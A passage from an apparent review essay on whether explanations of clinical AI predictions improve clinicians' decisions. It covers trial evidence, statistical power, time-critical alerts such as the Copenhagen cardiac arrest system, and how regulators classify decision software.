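Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. In their view, thorough evaluation should be the default for every system, and whether it needs an explanation is a separate question. They also stress that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Developers could therefore use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial.

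Using explanations to screen out bad models before a trial could reduce the share of false successes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 out of 100 candidate models benefit patients, and that a trial detects 80% of the useful models but also passes 5% of the useless ones. Eight useful models and about 4.5 useless ones would pass, so 36% of the models that passed would be useless. If developers first used explanations to find and remove half of the useless models, that share would fall to 22%. This assumes that developers can recognise a bad model from its explanations without throwing out good ones, which would need to be tested.

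But a hospital would still need the trials. An explanation describes how the model reached its output, and even a perfect description does not show whether the output is correct or whether acting on it helps. Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but agree that they cannot replace evidence of effectiveness. The asthma score shows the danger, since a reader without the relevant background could easily think of a reason for it, such as that people with asthma see their doctors more often.

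An untested explanation may also make users think they understand a model when they do not. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) warns against post hoc methods partly for this reason. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", as Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports. A doctor with this false impression might check the patient less carefully than she would after an alert with no explanation. She might also dismiss a correct alert because the explanation gave an implausible reason that played no part in the model's calculation.

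A hospital that adds an explanation to a validated alert cannot assume that the earlier trial still applies. The trial measured what doctors did when they saw the alert alone. With an explanation beside it, they may follow the alert more often, less often or in different cases, even though the model and its accuracy have not changed.

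## What trials show about clinicians' decisions

Some researchers have shown clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation and compared how often the clinicians were right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with an explanation.

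In a second review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) covered 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of the system's uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 found that some formats caused problems, such as mental overload or too much reliance on the system; some studies reported both. The 13 studies in the first review are more relevant to a hospital considering adding an explanation, because this seemingly more favourable count includes confidence scores as well as explanations and combines easier interpretation with better accuracy.

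### A gain in melanoma diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the CORA study, reports one of the clearer gains. Each of 76 dermatologists judged 16 magnified photographs, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles, with a classifier's diagnosis beside each one. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, but this time the screen also named the visual features that supported the diagnosis and outlined them on the image. Dermatologists use such features themselves, so the explanation was in familiar terms.

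Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = .013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist on average. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. That split is weaker evidence of an effect than the P value, because a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time if the explanations made no difference.

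The dermatologists' gain in accuracy may not be due only to agreeing with the classifier more often. In the 753 decisions used for an eye-tracking analysis, agreement rose from 85.5% to 87.4%, which is less than the gain in accuracy. With two possible diagnoses, this could only happen if the dermatologists also rejected slightly more of the classifier's errors. However, the accuracy figures come from a larger set of decisions, so this is only a hint that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

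An earlier experiment by Chanda and others, published in 2024, found no significant gain in accuracy from similar explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The newer classifier was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image, and the screen showed only the explanation the system was most confident about instead of all of them. The last reason seems plausible, since a list that includes doubtful features takes longer to read and is more likely to contain a mistake. But the researchers made all of these changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

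The study also had an artificial mix of cases. Half the images showed melanomas, and a doctor had thought every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. Most moles in an ordinary clinic are clearly benign, so a dermatologist there would have fewer difficult decisions that an explanation could improve.

### Gestational age and neurosurgery

In the pregnancy study by Nicolson and colleagues, adding an explanation to the model's estimate changed the ten clinicians' average error from 15.7 to 14.3 days, which was not a significant difference. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model treated as similar, with heatmaps marking the matching regions. Individual results varied widely. Six clinicians improved with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one by 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of cases. Another said the explanations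 "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and that clinician's error rose by 4.4 days.

The published test compared the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. Nicolson and colleagues also list every participant's change, so each clinician can be compared with themselves. A rough calculation from those changes gives a 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The prediction alone had reduced the error by 7.8 days. The explanation may have reduced it by more than half as much again, or it may have increased it slightly, and ten people are too few to tell.

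The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting its estimate every time than they did with either version of the advice. Sonographers normally measure the fetus and look up the result on a growth chart, and none of the clinicians had trained to estimate its age by eye. Someone without their own method may find it hard to judge whether the model's reasons are good.

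Din and colleagues describe a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons, who scored 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the system's predictions and 88.5% once they also had explanations. The predictions account for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

### When the explanation always comes last

In all three studies, clinicians worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with the explained version last. By then the dermatologists had practised on the same images, and the sonographers had gone through theirs twice. If a second look alone added two points to the dermatologists' accuracy, the explanation would account for only 0.8 points of the 2.8-point gain. The size of this practice effect is unknown because no group judged the images twice without explanations.

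Chanda and colleagues point out that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the evidence comes from radiology. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered their earlier answers, but they may still have become more used to the classifier or the task. Practice may also have affected the sonographers, who became slightly more confident at each stage. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that for some of them this may be because they were doing the task for the third time.

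A fixed order can also hide a benefit of explanations. A sonographer who has already seen the model's estimate and decided to ignore it may stick to that decision when the explanation appears. Participants may also have become bored by the third round.

Researchers can balance these effects by giving half of the participants the explained version first. But those participants may remember what the explanations taught them and do better on the unexplained cases too, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants, because clinicians differ so much in skill that two small groups may be unequal from the start.

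### How to read a null result

Many of these studies were probably too small to find a gain of the size that explanations might plausibly produce. For two separate groups, the number of decisions needed is roughly:

decisions per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions without and with the explanation. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a rise from 80% to 83%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.141) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,600 decisions per group.

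| True share of correct decisions | Independent decisions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 200 |
| 80% to 85% | 900 |
| 80% to 83% | 2,600 |
| 80% to 81% | 25,000 |

These numbers assume that every decision is independent, as if a different doctor made each one. In practice one doctor judges many cases, and a careful doctor tends to be right on most of them, so each further case from the same person adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the total by:

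1 + (cases per doctor − 1) × correlation between one doctor's answers

If each doctor judges 16 cases and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.75. The study then needs about 4,600 decisions per group, or nearly 290 doctors in each. It would need even more if all the doctors judged the same few images, since the result might then depend on which images the researchers picked.

Testing the same people in both conditions requires fewer decisions, because differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Suppose an explanation turns 9% of answers from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, again a net gain of three points. About 1,300 pairs of decisions would be enough to detect that gain, before allowing for the correlation. The melanoma study had 1,216, so it was just about large enough to detect the gain it reported. A study with separate groups would need roughly 26,000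 decisions in each to detect the neurosurgeons' 0.8-point difference, assuming their scores are shares of correct decisions.

A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not establish that there is no difference, and the confidence interval is more informative. If a hospital would consider an explanation worthwhile at a gain of two points, a result of +0.5 with an interval from −1 to +1.5 is a reason to drop it. With an interval from −6 to +7, the same result gives the hospital almost no basis for a decision.

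The same caution applies to counting studies. Of the 13 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no significant effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. If all 13 explanations helped a little and each study had a 40% chance of detecting it, about five studies would report a gain and eight would report no effect, which is close to the actual split. But studies of a helpful explanation would almost never find significant harm, so the two harmful results make it more likely that some explanations help and others do damage. Journals may also be more willing to publish a gain than a null result, in which case the true balance is less favourable than it looks.

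### When the advice is wrong

An explanation that is merely persuasive will seem useful in any experiment where the advice is mostly right, as in the invented hospital earlier. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because, as it acknowledges, it tested only correct advice. Anything that made participants agree with the advice more often would have improved their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice.

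In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues published an experiment on choosing antidepressants. Nicolson and colleagues cite it as evidence that clinicians made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation. However, the recommendations did not come from a real model, as Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) note in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. A wrong recommendation can also do harm by itself, so the explanation is to blame only if the same recommendation does less harm without it.

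In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations. They surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 saw explanations and 231 did not. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions.

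The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no advice. Clinicians who also saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who saw the biased predictions alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if that difference is real, the explanations recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues also report that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points compared with no advice, but this gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

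The explanations did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Defenders of explanations expect doctors to notice such clues. Perhaps the clues didn't help because highlighting an area of bone doesn't show that the model is responding to low bone density, let alone that it has confused old age with pneumonia. The clinicians were also generalists, and a radiologist might have found the highlighting odder.

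This trial is limited by its use of written cases, which carry no consequences and don't let clinicians examine the patient or ask a colleague, and by the deliberately severe bias of its models. A 2.3-point difference is also too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably, so the explanations may have helped slightly. But a hospital that wants explanations to protect patients from a badly biased model would need a much larger effect.

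Later experiments have had mixed results. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians trusted the system less when it explained incorrect advice. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Two of those three are also among the five that found an overall improvement, so their explanations made clinicians more accurate overall even though they accepted more of the system's errors.

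An experiment's results therefore depend heavily on the share of wrong advice, which the researchers choose. An explanation that simply persuades people to follow the advice would do well in the strep throat study, where all the advice was right, but would probably do badly if half the advice were wrong. Neither result would predict how it performs in a clinic where, say, one prediction in eight is wrong. A study that reports results for correct and incorrect advice separately is more useful, because a hospital can combine the two using its own system's error rate.

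### Specialists, generalists and juniors

Explanations might help less experienced clinicians most, since they have the most to learn. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found some support for this with X-rays. Nicolson and colleagues summarise the result as showing that clinicians who were not experts in the task could benefit from explanations, while experts showed no significant improvement. This doesn't quite show that the groups differed, because one group's gain can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two gains are nearly the same size.

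Other results conflict on whether experts gain more from explanations. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which experts benefited from explanations when the system was uncertain, and non-experts did not. In the melanoma study, years of experience had almost no correlation with the gain from explanations (−0.08). The 2024 experiment had found larger gains among dermatologists with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification). That experiment measured how often and how seriously they used the technique, which may be a better indication of skill than years in the job.

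There is more research on who benefits from AI advice in general. Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, nine found that experts and non-experts gained about equally, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. Strong and colleagues see signs that less experienced clinicians gain more, but they call this a hypothesis. These results do not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the advice itself.

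A clinician's skill matters even if an explanation affects everyone in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a junior doctor and a specialist judge the same 1,000 cases with a system that is right in 850. Both see an explanation that makes them 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice they disagree with, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Junior doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 650 | 860 |
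| Cases where only the system is right | 250 | 80 |
| Cases where only the clinician is right | 50 | 90 |
| Correct decisions gained by following more good advice | 25 | 8 |
| Correct decisions lost by following more bad advice | 5 | 9 |
| Net change | +20 | −1 |

The junior doctor gains 20 correct decisions and the specialist loses one, although neither has become better at judging the advice. These totals alone might suggest that juniors understand explanations better. To show whether that is true, a study would need to report how each group responds to right advice and to wrong advice.

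Specialists may respond differently from juniors. Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally trusted AI advice less. In five of ten studies they also followed it less often, and in two they were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. This protects them from errors, but they also miss more good advice. So juniors may need explanations that expose bad advice, while specialists may need ones that show when the system has detected something they missed, but designers rarely seem to treat these as different problems.

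Job titles may also be too crude a guide to who benefits from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether age, experience or earlier opinions about AI predicted which sonographers would benefit, and none did. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. Still, the effect of explanations ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse among people who nearly all had the same job.

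### What clinicians prefer

Asking clinicians which explanations they like is much easier than counting their errors. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate: attributions (each measurement's contribution to the risk), counterfactuals, and rules (conditions that were enough to make the model call the patient high-risk). The explanations came from a real neural network, which is unusual in this kind of study.

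Participants rated from −2 to +2 whether each explanation increased their trust in the prediction. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also scored highest for how well participants felt they understood the model, and led to the most changes in how participants ranked the measurements that mattered most for a patient. About three quarters wanted to see only the few most important contributions. After using the explanations, physicians considered them more important than before, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an on-screen explanation is unlikely to change.

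They recommend that developers prioritise attributions. This is reasonable advice about what clinicians will accept, but the study cannot show that attributions improve care. It did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and every patient was a high-risk case that the model had flagged. Clinicians reading attributions are also prone to the subtraction error described earlier, so they could find an attribution clear and still misread it.

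Clinicians can like an explanation and still accept many wrong predictions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to review predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital admission. Each clinician judged ten cases and rated three kinds of explanation. They preferred SHAP because it was simple. They also agreed with the predictions 86% of the time on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

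That implies that the clinicians often accepted wrong predictions. They made 100 judgements, 50 of them on wrong predictions. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with about 36 of the wrong ones, or 72%. "Wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and those decisions were not always the best ones. Bergomi and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often with unexplained predictions. But their preference for SHAP clearly did not show that they could use it to catch errors.

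Trust is also a poor guide to whether explanations improve performance. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, one of the two studies in which explanations worsened performance found that they increased trust or similar attitudes. One of the five studies in which explanations improved performance found that they made such attitudes less favourable. A hospital choosing between those two explanations by surveying its staff would therefore have picked the one that worsened performance.

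Clinicians may sometimes know whether an explanation is helping them. Sonographers who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). But Nicolson and colleagues also cite Nagendran and colleagues' prescribing experiment, which found no relationship between how useful doctors called an explanation and how much it influenced them. And in Gombolay and colleagues' 2024 study of neurology decisions, which Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

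The type of explanation that clinicians like may also differ from the type that helps them. In the imaging studies that Din and colleagues reviewed, attributions mostly improved clinicians' opinions of a system, whereas examples and medical concepts were also linked to better decisions. The melanoma explanations used such concepts, naming features that dermatologists already look for. But few experiments have directly compared how different types of explanation affect accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found two that compared different explanations of individual predictions, and neither found a difference in performance.

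## Time-critical decisions

People often call a decision too urgent for an explanation, as with the Copenhagen alert. They may mean that the patient could soon come to harm, that the clinician has only seconds to read the screen, or that she has many alerts to handle, and any of these can be true without the others.

Pathologists, for example, estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that counting the cells would take too long for routine use, so pathologists normally take a quick look. A wrong estimate can lead to the wrong treatment, but nobody would be harmed if the pathologist took another minute. An alert for patients who are getting worse in hospital may be the reverse. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) describe one in *The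 Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* that gives up to eight hours' warning of a serious condition, and it may be one of many alerts on a busy ward.

| Decision | How soon harm may follow | Time to read | Competing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest call | Minutes | Seconds, during a conversation | Few |
| Deterioration alert on a ward | Hours | Perhaps a minute | Often many |
| Tumour cell estimate | Weeks | Seconds, by custom | None, but many other samples |
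| Drug interaction warning | Often days | Seconds | Often many |

A decision is strictly time-critical if the time spent checking advice can harm the patient. Only the cardiac arrest call clearly meets this definition. Reading an explanation for ten seconds would use about a three-thousandth of an eight-hour warning. A nurse who has already had 40 alerts that day may still not read it, but fewer alerts would help her much more than a shorter explanation.

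### Two opposed arguments

The argument against explanations in emergencies is that they help only if someone reads them, and reading delays treatment. US rules on medical software reflect a similar assumption about time-critical decisions. The delay may also be longest where the explanation matters most. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with the model. The extra thought may improve accuracy, but it would also delay treatment for a patient in cardiac arrest.

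The opposite argument is that a clinician in an emergency can't order another test, look up a guideline or ask a colleague, so a quick explanation may be the only check available. It could reveal an obvious mistake. Hildt reports a related concern in the literature, that people will rely too heavily on black-box systems when they are short of time or overworked.

Both arguments depend on the particular decision, such as how long the explanation takes to read, what the clinician would have done in that time, and whether she has another way to check. The Copenhagen trial provides some of the numbers.

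### The 20-second calculation

Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 296 of 318 arrests. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert immediately, they would have recognised these arrests 20 seconds sooner. They would also have recognised the 22 they missed.

For the 296 arrests, an explanation that takes ten seconds to read would use up half of the 20-second gain. Dispatchers did not recognise the other 22 arrests at all, so an alert delayed by ten seconds could still have helped. On average, the alert came 1.39 minutes into a 6.94-minute call, which would have left the dispatcher about five and a half minutes to help.

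Suppose that, without explanations, dispatchers would act immediately on the 296 alerts but dismiss the other 22. Adding ten seconds to each of the 296 would cause a total delay of about 49 minutes. Each missed arrest that an explanation helped them recognise would save a little over five minutes. Explanations would therefore have to help dispatchers recognise about nine of the 22 to offset the delay. This assumes that the missed calls were of average length and that every minute is equally valuable, which is only roughly true.

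However, the trial's dispatchers did not act immediately. They recognised arrests 20 seconds after a visible alert, and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. A ten-second explanation that persuaded them to act on a visible alert would therefore have saved ten seconds. The argument that there is no time for an explanation holds only if dispatchers obey unexplained alerts, and few in Copenhagen did.

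The explanation would also have to help dispatchers recognise the many false alerts. If it made every alert look convincing, most of the ambulances sent in response would go to people who were not in cardiac arrest. Reading time would not be a problem, because ten seconds for each of the 2,581 alerts comes to about seven hours over 16 months, shared among all the dispatchers.

The opposite argument also has a weakness in this case, because the dispatcher can instead ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, which probably takes about as long as reading an explanation. But an explanation could also help the dispatcher decide what to ask. For example, a caller may say that her father is breathing when he is only gasping. If the screen highlighted "snoring", the dispatcher might ask her to describe each breath instead of accepting another "yes".

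### The Vienna triage experiment

Someone who decides from records alone can't question or examine the patient, so an explanation might be more useful to them. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 32 doctors at the Medical University of Vienna. Each doctor read the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, estimated the chance again, and chose between intensive and palliative care.

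For each patient, the researchers randomised whether a doctor saw a predefined survival figure alone or with a chart of influential factors. The figure was the same in both versions, but doctors thought they were using two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates.

The median weight on advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, not a significant difference (p = 0.115). Doctors did not change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway towards the computer's figure. Months later, the doctors who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at 7 out of 10 and in the other at 4.

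This experiment is a good example of trust differing from reliance, but it is weak evidence about useful explanations, because the researchers generated the chart's values at random and made up some of the factors. Doctors had good reason to ignore such a chart, and some did question it. The experiment suggests that an uninformative explanation did not make doctors follow the advice more, which is reassuring, although they later remembered trusting the system more when it gave invented reasons. Laxar and colleagues also report only how far the doctors moved their estimates, not whether the second estimates were more accurate.

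The experiment also doesn't show how urgency changes the effect of explanations, because every doctor had the same four-hour limit. That allowed about four minutes per patient, and the median doctor used about three and finished an hour early. Doctors sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, with no detectable change in how much weight they gave the advice. But by then they were also more practised and probably more tired, so the speed-up can't replace a comparison between different time limits.

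### Experiments that varied the time limit

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
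| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The reliance measure equals weight on advice whenever the final estimate lies between the participant's first estimate and the AI's. It rose significantly under time pressure (p = 0.017), but participants did not give up correct judgements more often. When they did, the average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), though with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be chance.

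A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. Participants switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those switches were mistakes. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but at the threshold that decides whether the test is reliable, the switches it prompted introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

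Whenever participants saw the AI's estimate, they also saw explanations in the form of similar example images and marks on the cells the system had detected. The experiment therefore can't show what the explanations added, but it found that reliance on the AI can increase under time pressure even with explanations on the screen.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found something similar with lay people, who solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In one experiment with 316 participants, those under time pressure were faster and accepted more wrong advice when they saw a recommendation and its explanation before making their own decision than when they received other forms of help. Participants without time pressure did not show this pattern. In an earlier experiment with 159 participants,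 people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timer was removed. If clinicians are similar, they might carry habits from a busy shift into a quiet one.

The order of the advice and the clinician's own judgement also seems to matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with lay people. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants made their own decision first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. Time pressure seems to have made people in both experiments stick with whatever came first. This might help explain the Copenhagen result, because the dispatcher had been listening for over a minute by the time the alert appeared and had probably already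 formed an impression.

Experiments differ on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found more reliance under pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied less on an automated aid when time was short.

Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to emergency medicine. Thirty-five trauma clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They made more correct decisions when an AI summarized the patient's information and made a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the results with and without the recommendation did not differ significantly either. Neither kind of help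 slowed them down, which suggests that clinicians can take in some extra information in an emergency if it appears while the case unfolds. However, everyone worked under time pressure, and a summary of the patient's findings is not quite an explanation of a model's output.

None of these experiments varied the explanation and the time limit independently. To do this, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of explanation or no explanation and short or long time limit. They would also need many participants, because detecting that time pressure changes the effect of an explanation by three percentage points takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a three-point effect of the explanation itself.

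### What patients and clinicians ask for

Patients might accept an unexplained decision in an emergency but want reasons when there is more time. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries in England that can help check this. The 36 jurors spent five days hearing from experts and discussing automated decisions, then chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained one that was as accurate as the expert, and an unexplained one that was more accurate.

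| Decision | Jurors who chose the unexplained, most accurate system |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 33 of 36 (92%) |
| Selecting job applicants | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Deciding how to deal with an offender | 8 of 36 (22%) |

Jurors thought saving time was less critical in the kidney transplant case than in the stroke case, yet they cared at least as much about accuracy, so urgency probably wasn't their main reason for valuing it. They talked more about the effect on the patient. One compared a transplant to the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors who preferred some explanation for job applicants or offenders often wanted those people to learn how to do better next time.

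The votes show what jurors would give up for accuracy when they have to choose. Participants in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* were likewise told that more accurate systems are often harder to explain. But adding an explanation to the Copenhagen alert would not make the model less accurate. The jurors were also considering fully automated decisions and explanations for the people affected by them, whereas a dispatcher needs an explanation to help her decide whether to act on the alert.

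In 2024, Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype of the deterioration alert. For each patient, the prototype displayed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction, according to two explanation methods whose results did not always match.

The disagreement bothered the clinicians surprisingly little. They treated the alert as a reason to examine the patient, whichever factor it named. One senior nurse said she would take an accurate warning seriously even if the explanation was poor. Several wanted trends in breathing or blood pressure instead of facts they already knew, such as the link between longer hospital stays and more complications. Seven asked for short, optional explanations, six for an indication of certainty or possible bias, and five for graphics they could read at a glance.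 Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a system is new, and less once clinicians have seen how well it performs.

These wishes are sensible, but the interviews can't show whether meeting them would help patients. Clinicians had up to an hour to discuss a prototype, and every prediction they saw was correct. They might have been less relaxed about conflicting explanations if some alerts had been false. Brown and colleagues' experiment on deterioration alerts has a similar limitation.

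On a ward with many alerts, explanations could be worthwhile if they helped staff decide which patients to see first. Suppose a team gets 40 alerts in a shift, eight of them for patients who really are getting worse, and each bedside check takes ten minutes. Checking everyone would take six hours and 40 minutes. Reading a ten-second explanation for every alert would take less than seven minutes, so the explanations would save time if they allowed the team to safely skip even one check. But if they led the team to skip one of the eight patients who were getting worse, the time saved would hardly be worth it.

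### Quicker alternatives

A one-glance cue could shorten the ten seconds to one or two. In Copenhagen, the screen might display the single phrase that most influenced the alert, or the next question to ask. The dispatcher can use an instruction such as "ask about each breath" even if it contains no information about the model. A single phrase is riskier, because it leaves out everything else that contributed to the alert and could make a weak case look strong. Neither cue has been trialled in emergency dispatch, so both would need the same testing as a longer explanation.

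A confidence level is just as quick to read, but the Swedish dispatchers followed their tool almost equally often whether its colour signalled high or low confidence. It may be better for the software to act on the confidence level directly, by placing the most certain alerts at the top of a ward's list or holding back the least certain, so that busy staff don't have to interpret a percentage. In Copenhagen, a stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cardiac arrests.

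Training takes no time during the call. A course like the one Amann and colleagues propose can teach staff why a quick check is worthwhile even though most alerts are false. It can also set out in advance what to do after each alert, so staff have one less decision to make during the emergency. It can't help them judge whether a particular alert is true. An explanation of the alert might, but only if the reasons given for true alerts are recognisably different from those given for false ones.

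The remaining option is to give the explanation later. One juror thought reasons were relevant only when a case goes wrong and leads to an enquiry. But dispatchers could also learn from ordinary cases by reviewing last month's alerts, with the influential phrases highlighted and the outcome beside each one. They might get better at recognising gasping even when the system gives no alert. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect, which is the difference between how people decide without the tool after using it for a while and how they would decide if they had never had it. The effect can be negative if people come to depend on the tool.

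For such reviews, the service would have to store the transcript as it stood when the alert appeared and the version of the model that raised the alert. Otherwise the highlighted words might come from a later part of the call, or from an updated model that would never have raised the alert. The reviews should also include arrests for which no alert appeared, because dispatchers who study only the alerts will learn to recognise the cases that the model already catches.

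## Whether the algorithm informs, drives or determines the decision

A doctor who sees a 31% risk of sepsis and then examines the patient makes her own decision about treatment. If the hospital's software orders antibiotics as soon as the risk passes 20%, she has no part in that decision. Many systems fall between these two cases, and what an explanation can add depends partly on how much of the decision the clinician still makes.

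### Two classifications with similar words

Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body that advised the federal government on algorithms of every kind, distinguishes three roles:

- Algorithm-based (the algorithm informs): a person decides, wholly or partly on information that an algorithm calculated.
- Algorithm-driven (the algorithm drives): a person decides, but the algorithm's output restricts her real ability to choose.
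- Algorithm-determined (the algorithm determines): the output takes effect automatically, and nobody decides the individual case.

Medical device regulators use some of the same words differently. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sorts software by how much its information matters to a healthcare decision. "Treat or diagnose" means that the information leads to immediate or near-term action, for example because the software detects a disease. "Drive clinical management" covers aids to diagnosis or treatment, triage, and early signs of disease that guide the next test or treatment. "Inform" covers information less closely tied to what happens next, such as a list of treatment options.

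So the regulators' classes measure how directly the output leads to action, while the Commission's measure how free the person is. The same system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Neither body classified the examples below, but its definitions suggest roughly this:

| Example | Data Ethics Commission | IMDRF |
|---|---|---|
| A ward screen shows a sepsis risk, and a doctor examines the patient | Informs | Drive |
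| Software detects a stroke on a scan, and a specialist reads the scan herself | Informs | Treat or diagnose |
| The Copenhagen alert appears during a call | Informs or drives, depending on the dispatcher's real freedom | Drive, or treat or diagnose |
| Software screens for eye disease, and no doctor looks at the photographs | Determines | Treat or diagnose |

Explanations also matter less in the regulators' scheme. IMDRF lists transparency and the user's ability to notice a wrong output among the factors that affect patient safety, but neither changes a system's category, so adding an explanation to the Copenhagen alert would not change its category.

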